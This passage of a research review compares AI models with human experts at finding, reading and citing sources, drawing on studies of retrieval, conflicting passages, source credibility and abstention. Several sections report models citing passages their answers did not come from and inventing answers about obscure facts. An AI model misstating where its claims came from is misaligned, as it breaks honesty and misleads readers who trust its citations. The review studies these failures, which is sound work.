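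The sources were also unusually good. Every document was a summary by specialists, and neither the models nor the experts had to judge whether a website was trustworthy. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians did far better with a collection like this than with the open web. So the study is good evidence that a model can find and read the right page in a trusted collection about as well as the people who maintain it. Iyer and colleagues consider it justifiable to use a model to direct visitors to the right page of the database, but they expect general chatbots that aren't designed this way to give poor advice.

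The experts took a median of 140 seconds per question, while the models answered almost instantly once the system had retrieved the documents. When accuracy is this close, the difference in speed may matter more.

### Written answers that readers preferred to an expert's

Asai and colleagues tested written answers to questions about the scientific literature, which resemble expert advice more closely than multiple-choice answers do. Their system, OpenScholar, retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and adds results from a web search and an academic search engine. A model then drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on the draft, and searches again if a comment points to a gap. It then checks whether its statements have citations that support them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the system with the University of Washington, and *Nature* published the work in February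 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, all with at least three years of research experience, wrote and answered 108 questions in their own fields. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and they spent an average of 56 minutes on each question. Sixteen scientists then compared the experts' answers with those of GPT-4o without search and two versions of OpenScholar, one built on GPT-4o and the other on a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The last column below counts each tie as half a win.

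| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred | Score with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 38.8% |
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 57.0% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 73.4% |

Readers may have liked OpenScholar's answers simply because they were longer. In the 2024 version of the paper, its answers were 2.4 times as long as the experts' with GPT-4o and 2.0 times as long with the smaller model. For the *Nature* version, Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives different averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two systems and 424 for the experts.

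Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length on 50 of the questions. They asked GPT-4o to summarize OpenScholar's answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged 333 words, close to the length of an expert's answer. Raters preferred the shortened answer to the expert's or called it a tie 75% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the full answers, so removing the extra length made little difference.

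That is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it leaves some doubt. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The 75% also combines wins and ties, so some wins could have become ties without changing the figure. And a summary of a long answer can pack in more material than an answer that was short from the start. The shortened answers scored 4.6 out of 5 for coverage, compared with 4.4 for the full ones. The breadth of the answers seems to matter more than their length. Asai and colleagues ran this test only on the GPT-4o version, so length could still explain the smaller model's narrower win.

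A more serious problem is that preferences don't measure accuracy. The raters spent about five minutes on each comparison. The postgraduates who graded HalluHard's research answers needed about that long for a single claim, so OpenScholar's raters can't have checked many of the citations. When Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the raters' explanations, they found that 29% mentioned coverage as a deciding factor and only 9% mentioned citations. Raters also liked the GPT-4o version far more than the smaller version, even though it scored lower on these questions in an automatic check that combines citation recall and precision (37.5 out of 100, against 42.8).

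Those citation scores may be too low, because the check penalizes a sentence when its supporting citation appears in the next one. Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar's citations are about as accurate as the experts', but raters complained that the system sometimes cited outdated or less representative papers, a fault that a specialist would notice but a client would not. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers don't think such systems can fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

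Twelve of the 16 raters had also written answers, although none rated answers to their own questions. If they felt any loyalty to their fellow writers, it would have counted against OpenScholar.

Well before OpenScholar, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *WebGPT*. They trained a version of GPT-3 to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations in a text-based web browser, then write an answer from what it had saved. People used the same browser to answer the same kind of question, mostly from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred the model's answers to the people's 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Counting ties the same way, OpenScholar's smaller version scored 57%.

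This comparison was unusually fair in some respects. The people and the model used the same browser, wrote in a similar style and gave references, so raters had few clues about which answers came from the model. Nakano and colleagues trust this result more than their model's 69% success rate against the top-voted Reddit answers, which usually have no references and were often written with little effort.

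In other respects the comparison favoured the model. It produced 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human ratings, picked the one that raters would probably like best. The human demonstrators didn't get 64 attempts, and they were freelance contractors, not specialists, so the 56% doesn't show that the model wrote better answers than an expert would. On factual accuracy alone, the model and the demonstrators did about equally well.

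### Where people did better

WebGPT had more trouble with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It performed worse than humans, giving answers that were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. When a question asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the model replied that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suspect it failed because these questions were unlike the ones in its training. The model dates from 2021, so these results don't indicate current error rates, but they show that a system can outperform people on ordinary questions and still do badly on subjects where the web is full of nonsense.

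People also clearly outscored models on *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of how well AI systems understand a person from written evidence. On questions of fact and memory, the human score was 96.5 and the best model's was 75.4. The human participants were three people with master's-level training in literature or linguistics. The same judge model graded all the answers with no indication of which were human, so a generally strict judge can't explain the 21-point gap. Three is a small sample, but the participants would have to be very unusual to account for the gap.

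The results vary with the task. When the answer is on one page of a trusted collection, a good model is about as accurate as an expert. When the task is to summarize a literature, readers tend to prefer the model's answer because it covers more, but the researchers checked accuracy less closely than reader preference. People have done better than models on questions that exploit misconceptions and on questions that require close reading about a person, though the result on misconceptions is five years old. No lawyer or doctor advised a real client in any of these experiments.

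### People who use a model

Many professionals now use models, which raises the question of whether a person with a model does better than either alone. Froma and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which working with AI tended to lower people's performance on decisions and raise it on more open-ended tasks. Looking up a fact to make a decision combines elements of both kinds of task.

*SciDaSynth*, a tool that uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help researchers extract data from scientific papers, saved people time in its evaluation but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Their accuracy stayed below 90% with or without the tool, even though the questions were simple.

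Froma and colleagues ran a larger experiment designed to resemble office work. They recruited people online who were supposed to have no experience in the field, and asked them nine questions about the flight manual, such as what a pilot should do if a door opens in mid-flight. Participants had the manual as a PDF and an assistant that retrieved passages from it, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. The assistant ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The researchers excluded eight people who had used other tools, which left 112.

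With all three models, people who had the assistant were significantly more accurate than the assistant alone. But the assistant alone had only one attempt, with the researchers' exact wording of the question. Participants usually started by pasting in the question too. If that didn't work, they split it into parts, gave the assistant a relevant passage they found in the manual, or worked backwards from the multiple-choice options. Newer models can revise their own searches, so they might get some of the same benefit without a person.

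The experiment had no group that used only the manual, so it can't show whether the assistant helped. Participants used the assistant alone for 66% of their answers, the assistant and the manual together for 25%, and the manual alone for 7%.

People's ratings of the assistant were a poor guide to how accurately they answered with it. They were about as accurate with the 8-billion-parameter model as with the 70-billion one, and less accurate with the smallest. But when asked whether they could rely on the assistant, they rated the 8-billion model lowest, at an average of 3.4 out of 5. The smallest model averaged 3.8 and the largest 4.2, and only the difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion models was statistically significant. People who decide how much to check based on how reliable an assistant feels could easily check the wrong answers.

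Having the source open didn't always help either. Participants did worst on a question about how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. That is a 180-degree turn, but the assistant often gave the time for a full circle. Many participants copied that time, although the text often clearly described a 360-degree turn.

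## How models choose and read their sources

Models can misread a source they have in front of them, as the people who copied the wrong turning time did. This bears on the comparison's first premise, that a model consults sources as an expert does. An expert looking something up has to find useful material, read it correctly, decide whether to believe it, and be honest about where each claim came from. Models are better at some of these tasks than at others.

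### Finding useful passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, examined the search step in unusual detail. They used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. With retrieval, the models received the 16 top-ranked passages from a collection of research articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference work and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages, the citations and the answers.

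Each question had a list of statements that a correct answer must contain. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly, and only 22% of the passages did. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported about a third of the required statements. The search did worse on exam questions (15% relevant) than on patients' questions (28%). Kim and colleagues attributed this to the long case histories in the exam questions.

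This definition of relevance is strict, since a passage with good background on the right disease could fail to meet it. But some passages were useless. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy, and Llama answered by describing her.

The models also had trouble picking out the relevant passages. GPT-4o cited about 4.4 of the 16 passages per answer, and only 1.8 of those were relevant. Random picks would have been relevant about 22% of the time, so both models did roughly twice as well as chance.

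| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Share of relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Effect of retrieval on answers with no factual error | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Effect of retrieval on the share of true statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Effect of retrieval on required statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

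The largest fall, from 68% to 62% of GPT-4o's answers, amounts to 12 answers out of 200. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were true, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, every measure moved in the same direction for both models, so retrieval fairly clearly didn't help them.

Kim and colleagues looked at cases where retrieval made an answer worse. GPT-4o correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't apply to the case. Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models first gave the length of the illness, but after retrieving passages about past epidemics, they gave the length of the flu season.

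People also change some right answers to wrong ones when they search, but the physicians who used PubMed had more wrong answers to correct than GPT-4o did. On MedQA, another set of exam questions, GPT-4o got 92.2% right without retrieval, and standard retrieval lowered its score no matter how many passages it received. It is harder to imagine a person making the comic-book mistake, because a doctor who searched for poison ivy and got a comic-book character would search again, which neither model could do.

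Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model drafted an answer and used the draft as a new search query. On MedQA questions, this raised the share of passages that an automatic filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%. In the second, that filter, a copy of Llama trained on the experts' judgments, removed irrelevant passages before the model saw them. With both remedies, Llama scored up to 12.0 points higher than without retrieval on one medical test and up to 8.2 points higher on another. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same tests, but nothing on three others where it already scored between 86% and 93%. These are the best results across six settings for the number of passages, so typical gains would be smaller.

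GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and in the main experiment each had to work with the results of a single search. Newer models can read the results, reject them and try another query, which is close to what the two remedies do, so these models should fail less often at this step. Kim and colleagues didn't test any of them.

Reading more of each page also seems to help. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a small research agent whose citations supported their claims 45% of the time at first and 58% when it saw more of each source. But the agent still cited only about 40% of the evidence it should have, because its search hadn't found the rest.

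### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

In the prolactin case, GPT-4o had the right answer and gave it up because of something it had retrieved. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often this happens in 15 systems, including fairly recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They first asked each system questions without any documents and recorded which questions it answered correctly. Then they asked again with a passage in which they had changed one statement. In their example, they changed the city where a fictional institute began from Northbridge to Southbridge. The "misleading rate" is the share of a system's initially correct answers that changed to the planted wrong answer.

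Each system worked under two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the main source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft instruction was to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives the misleading rates for TriviaQA, one of the three sets of general questions, and for English medical exam questions.

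| System | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical, strict | Medical, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Average of seven large models offered as online services | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Average of four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

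The results under the strict instruction mostly measure obedience, since a clerk who has to report what a file contains isn't gullible for reporting a false date in it. The results under the soft instruction are closer to how one would judge an expert. Under the soft instruction, the two best-known models abandoned between 6% and 10% of their correct answers.

The systems also had to reply with a short phrase, which left no room for an objection. Some models do object when they can write more. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a different experiment in *Cited but Unused*, putting false dates into passages and letting models write whole sentences. In about a quarter of cases, a model with 14 billion parameters gave the passage's date, added the date it remembered, and remarked that the source seemed wrong, much as a careful expert would. Smaller models from the same family almost never did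 this.

A model shouldn't always stick to its memory, or there would be no point in searching. Suppose its memory is right about a certain kind of question with probability *m*, a passage is right with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, then

$$P(\text{passage is right}) = \frac{s(1-m)}{s(1-m) + m(1-s)}$$

This is more than one half exactly when *s* is greater than *m*, so the model should follow either the source or its memory, whichever is more reliable on that kind of question. GPT-5.6 answered 91.2% of the medical questions correctly from memory. If a passage from a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts it, the passage has a 28% chance of being the correct one. On an obscure subject where the model's memory is right 30% of the time, the same passage would have a 90% chance.

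One fixed instruction can't suit both cases. In a separate check with two small models, Zhou and colleagues found that the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for one and 9.7 for the other. Both models used accurate passages to fix their own wrong answers about 70% of the time under either instruction, with no measurable gain from the strict one.

The position of a false statement also matters a little, though an expert has no good reason to believe a sentence more because it comes last. Averaged over all 15 systems on the trivia questions, the strict misleading rate was 37.0% when the planted answer came near the end of the passage, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A follow-up with two models reproduced only the higher rate at the end, and only under the strict instruction.

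Irrelevant text can make a model's answers worse even when it contradicts nothing. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o sometimes didn't cite a retrieved passage that supported a required statement. It covered 60.6% of such statements, compared with 65.3% of the same statements when it had no passages. The other passages may have distracted it. Poor passages seem to affect small models more. When Llama cited an irrelevant passage, 85.5% of its statements were true, compared with 93.8% when it cited a relevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.2% and 97.1%. The wildlife conservation study found the same pattern when it added an irrelevant document.

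People also give up right answers because of something they have read. The physicians who used PubMed gave up 18% of their right answers, while GPT-5.6 gave up 9.8% on medical questions under the soft instruction. This doesn't show that physicians are more gullible, because they were reading genuine abstracts with no planted errors, and some of the right answers they gave up must have been lucky guesses on yes/no questions.

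Zhou and colleagues switched off live search, so none of the systems could look for a second source. A model that noticed the conflict and searched again might find several accurate pages and keep its answer. But a model that can search won't necessarily do this. The four agents trained to search had the highest misleading rates under the soft instruction, although they differ from the other systems in too many ways to attribute this to their training.

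### Judging which sources to believe

The formula above assumes that the model can estimate how reliable a source is. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested what influences a model's answer when web pages disagree. They collected contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and found real web pages on both sides. They then gave a model each question with one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and recorded which paragraph its answer agreed with. They repeated this with many pairs to calculate each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model agreed with it.

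The researchers then edited the paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, although the line contained no evidence. Changes that tend to make text more credible to people, such as adding scientific references, had little effect or lowered the win rate. The models seemed to favour text that matched the question over text that gave good reasons.

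The test put the models at a disadvantage by showing them paragraphs without a web address or date. An expert judging aspartame research that way would lose the most useful clue, which is who wrote it. The models are also old. The newest are GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how naming a source affects a model's choice between conflicting claims. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a person, building or event, which was fictional so that the models couldn't know the answer from training. They measured how likely a model was to choose each version, first without sources and then with a source named for each. The change in probability showed how much the source mattered. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.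 All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

These are sensible rules of thumb, but the models' preference could reverse when Schuster and colleagues simply repeated a claim from a less credible source. This is a serious weakness on the web, where dozens of sites may copy one report. People also tend to follow a majority, but an expert should check whether ten articles offer independent evidence or repeat the same source.

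In a real product, the search engine determines which sources the model sees. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked each assistant about every claim in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who believed it. They looked up the cited websites in a database of credibility ratings and had a judge model check whether the cited pages supported the answers.

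| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Rated sources with low credibility | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Claims that a cited source supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |

Most of the remaining sources had middling ratings. Low-credibility sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, so GPT-5 had many more chances to include one. Users who already believed a claim got slightly more low-credibility sources from the two OpenAI models, though the difference was within the margin of error.

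Bad sources were more common on the war in Ukraine, where the four assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times. Roughly three quarters of those citations were to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. Vykopal and colleagues note growing concern that propagandists flood the web with articles to influence AI systems. If models favour claims they see repeated, as Schuster and colleagues found, this tactic could work even on a model that prefers newspapers and governments.

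The task was probably easier because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. About 89% of the conversations with each OpenAI model cited at least one fact-checking site, so the assistants could often rely on someone else's verdict, as the models in the Stanford study did. A new rumour that nobody has checked would be a harder test. This study scored the sources and whether they supported the answer, but not whether the assistant's verdict on the claim was right.

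GPT-5's results suggest that reasoning before answering helps a model choose credible sources. GPT-5 switched on its "thinking" mode by itself in 58 of the 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible and 0.4% had low credibility, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the others. The improvement appeared on all five topics, so a different mix of topics can't explain it. But GPT-5 may have used the mode for claims on which good sources were easier to find. Vykopal and colleagues published the work in March 2026 but ran the tests in the second half of 2025, so newer assistants may do better.

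None of these studies gave experts the same task. Research on the general public, which Wan and colleagues review, found that people check facts, weigh arguments and consider who is speaking, but also go by how a website looks. Professionals aren't reliably good at judging sources either, as Mayo Clinic clinicians showed when they chose their own websites. A specialist's advantage is probably greatest within her own field, where she knows which papers are outdated. The scientists who rated OpenScholar's answers complained about outdated papers.

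### Citing a source the answer didn't come from

Readers can't see whether a model took a claim from the page it cites, so Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. The model first answered each question from five passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that carried a citation in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added phrase provided no information, and the passage the model had originally cited was still available. A model that cites what it has used should keep citing the original passage, while one that only matches words may switch to the altered one.

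When the phrase was in a randomly chosen passage and also appeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

The 55% is hard to interpret, because a model will often keep citing a passage it already cites, whatever anyone adds to it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and included control runs without the planted words. In those runs, the model cited the already-cited passages every time, if a citation anywhere in the answer counts.

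Planting four words in relevant but uncited passages moved the citation to them in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the model, the way of choosing the words and the scoring all differed.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The test has a weakness here, because a hasty reader might think the altered summary supports the claim. Some of the switches may therefore come from careless reading rather than from matching a citation to a finished answer.

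Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether a claim came from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the true fact, that fact couldn't have come from the passages. In six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of these remembered claims, nearly as often as to claims taken from the passages, even though the cited passages no longer contained the true facts. A standard automatic check of whether sources support claims did no better than chance at separating remembered claims from the rest.

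The models relied on memory more often when the planted date was absurd. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date was wrong by two to five years to 16.3% when it was wrong by more than a century. Zhou and colleagues would count such an answer as a success because the model kept a right answer despite a false passage, while Abbas and colleagues count it as a failure because the citation misstates where the answer came from. The two verdicts are compatible, since a person who distrusts a source can sensibly answer from memory but shouldn't then cite that source.

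Something similar may happen in ordinary medical answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, more than half of the passages that GPT-4o cited were irrelevant, but 95.2% of the statements citing irrelevant passages were true. GPT-4o probably produced many of these statements from memory. It may have taken others from the passages, because a passage that supports none of the required statements can still support a minor one.

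Human authors also cite works they haven't read, often by copying a reference from another paper. That would explain some quotation errors, such as the one about Korsakoff's syndrome. Unfaithful citation is therefore a weak reason to rank models below human authors, but it means that a link doesn't prove its author, human or model, has read the page.

More searching may not fix this problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers after a search. None cited more faithfully than the original, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. All the models were small and the agents worked from fixed passages, so larger systems that run their own searches could behave differently. But a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the page it used, and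 Khan and Bhuyan propose rewarding faithful citation directly.

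## Knowing when to search and when not to answer

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to report that it found nothing. A good expert notices a gap in her knowledge, searches for the answer, and says so if she finds nothing reliable. A model may have one of these three abilities without the others.

### Deciding whether to search

Searching can do harm, as when a retrieved passage led GPT-4o to call a normal prolactin level abnormal. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tried to predict when searching would help. They had two small models, with 8 and 10 billion parameters, answer thousands of factual questions with and without five passages from Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several articles, the passages made more than 30% of one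 model's answers worse. Some of those answers must have been only slightly worse, because the quality scores are on a continuous scale.

The table shows how the 10-billion-parameter model did with keyword search under four policies. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1. The "ideal choice" always takes the better of the two answers, which requires knowing the right answer.

| Policy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
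|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always retrieve | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Follow a predictor that reads the model's internal state | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Ideal choice | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

Always retrieving is much better than never retrieving. Choosing perfectly for each question whether to retrieve would add another 0.06 to 0.08, and the predictor captured about 30% of that gain on two sets of questions and 8% on HotpotQA. Some of the remaining gain is probably unachievable, because picking the better of two answers afterwards improves the score even when they differ only by luck.

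Predictors that used only the words of the question predicted the actual benefit poorly, with correlations no higher than 0.15. The best predictor used both finished answers and reached 0.89, but it requires generating two answers to choose one. The predictor in the table avoids this by using the model's internal state just before it starts to write, once with the passages and once without. Its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. All the predictors that worked well needed the search results, so they can help a system decide whether to use what a search found, but not whether to run one.

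With a better search method, which matched passages by meaning, the predictor in the table improved less on always searching, and sometimes not at all, probably because there is less to gain from skipping a search that returns good results. For small models like these, always searching looks like a reasonable default. Large models know more, so searching could turn more of their right answers into wrong ones, but Dado and colleagues didn't test any. Their results also don't show how well commercial products decide when to search, because companies that make this decision before seeing any results may have better methods than counting rare words.

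### When the documents don't contain the answer

After a search, a model has to recognize whether it found enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a single document that gives his home as Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a page with the wrong birthplace is sufficient for a question about where someone was born. This lets a system check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

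The models declined fewer questions when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Emergency residents also marked far fewer answers as unsure after using Google. A model ought to decline less often when it has the right page, though Joren and colleagues find the fall paradoxical. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Gemini declined everything without documents. The documents supplied were sufficient for 77% of the questions, so an ideal model given them would have declined at most 23%.

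In a smaller test that separates good reasons for answering from bad ones, the researchers labelled 115 questions and their documents by hand. The documents were insufficient for 52 of the questions.

| Model | Documents | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
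| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

All three models declined to answer far more often when the documents lacked the necessary information, so they could partly tell when it was missing. But Claude still answered 24 of the 52 questions with insufficient documents and got 19 wrong, although it was almost never wrong when the documents were sufficient. GPT-4o answered 20 of the 52 and got 8 wrong.

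Making models decline whenever the documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models were right between 35% and 62% of the time with insufficient documents. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer, sometimes the documents supplied one missing link, and sometimes the model guessed correctly on a yes/no question. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency of the documents and the model's self-reported confidence to decide which answers to hold back. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by between 2% and 10%.

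Training a model to say "I don't know" worked less well. On a set of multi-step questions, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters declined to answer 11.8% of the time and was wrong 59.4% of the time. After training on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer, it declined only 1% to 2% of the time and was wrong about 75% of the time. Presumably the other four fifths of the examples taught it to give an answer.

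*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Amazon, tests the same ability on longer answers. Professional annotators labeled about 35,000 retrieved passages for its 2,366 questions. For 427 of the questions, the passages didn't contain enough information for an answer, and the right response was to say so. GPT-4o did this most often, for 31.1% of them, compared with 25.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.2% for an open Mistral model.

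Unnecessary refusals were rare. No model declined more than 3.3% of the questions that it could have answered from the passages, and GPT-4o declined 2.3%. GPT-4o correctly declined about 133 questions, wrongly declined about 45, and answered nearly 300 that it should have declined. Not all of those answers were false, because a correct answer from memory also counts as a failure to decline.

A model may be less likely to decline a question when asked for a long answer, because with five passages on roughly the right subject it can always write something related. Passages were insufficient more often for questions about fast-changing subjects, where many were out of date. We would expect a lawyer who found only a superseded statute to notice that it was out of date.

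The models in both studies date from 2024. The results show how a model with search can go wrong, but current models may well decline to answer more often.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues followed up HalluHard's main results with 350 short questions to find out when models make things up and when they admit ignorance. Some questions were about details of things that don't exist, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". Others were about details of real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist or the identifier of a research paper with six citations. For art and research, the researchers used the same question templates for real and invented items, so that only the kind of item differed.

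Models declined to answer questions about invented items more often than questions about obscure real ones, for which they tended to make up answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contains nothing about an invented painting but a little about an obscure real one, so the model partly recognizes the real one and a guess has some chance of being right.

This is a problem for a model that decides for itself when to search. A search would often settle a question about a real but obscure paper, but half-recognizing the title may lead the model to skip the search. For the same reason, a test that uses only invented items will make models seem more careful than they are.

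Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on how often models declined to answer. GPT-5.2 declined much more often with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reasoning made models less likely to decline.

### How often models guess without search

The firm Artificial Analysis publishes the best-known figures on guessing. In November 2026 it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and in late October a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong more than half the time, but the rate leaves out every question the model got right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the test, define it as

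$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined. Suppose a model with a rate of 59% answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It then gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24. It is wrong on 24% of all the questions and on about 28% of those it answers.

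Jackson and colleagues gave the models no search, other tools or documents, and told them to answer only if confident because declining was better than being wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a newer version of the test with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. That version still measures what a model knows, so the late-2026 rates are almost certainly closed-book too. They don't show how often either model is wrong when it can search. But they are relevant to the first of the expert's abilities, noticing a gap in one's knowledge, because a model that can't tell what it doesn't know may not realize that it should search.

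A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model a good adviser. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows very little and declines to answer almost everything it doesn't know. Among the models in the 2025 paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues think such a model may suit work with search tools, since it can recognize what it doesn't know and look it up.

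The rate can change quickly between versions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell at maximum effort from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. Changes this large suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model, not only on how much the model knows.

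OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was far lower than 51%. Its launch post first gave 4.2% and a few hours later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The two organizations can't have been measuring the same thing. A rate that divides errors by all of a model's answers will be much lower than one that leaves correct answers out of the denominator, and easier questions would lower it further.

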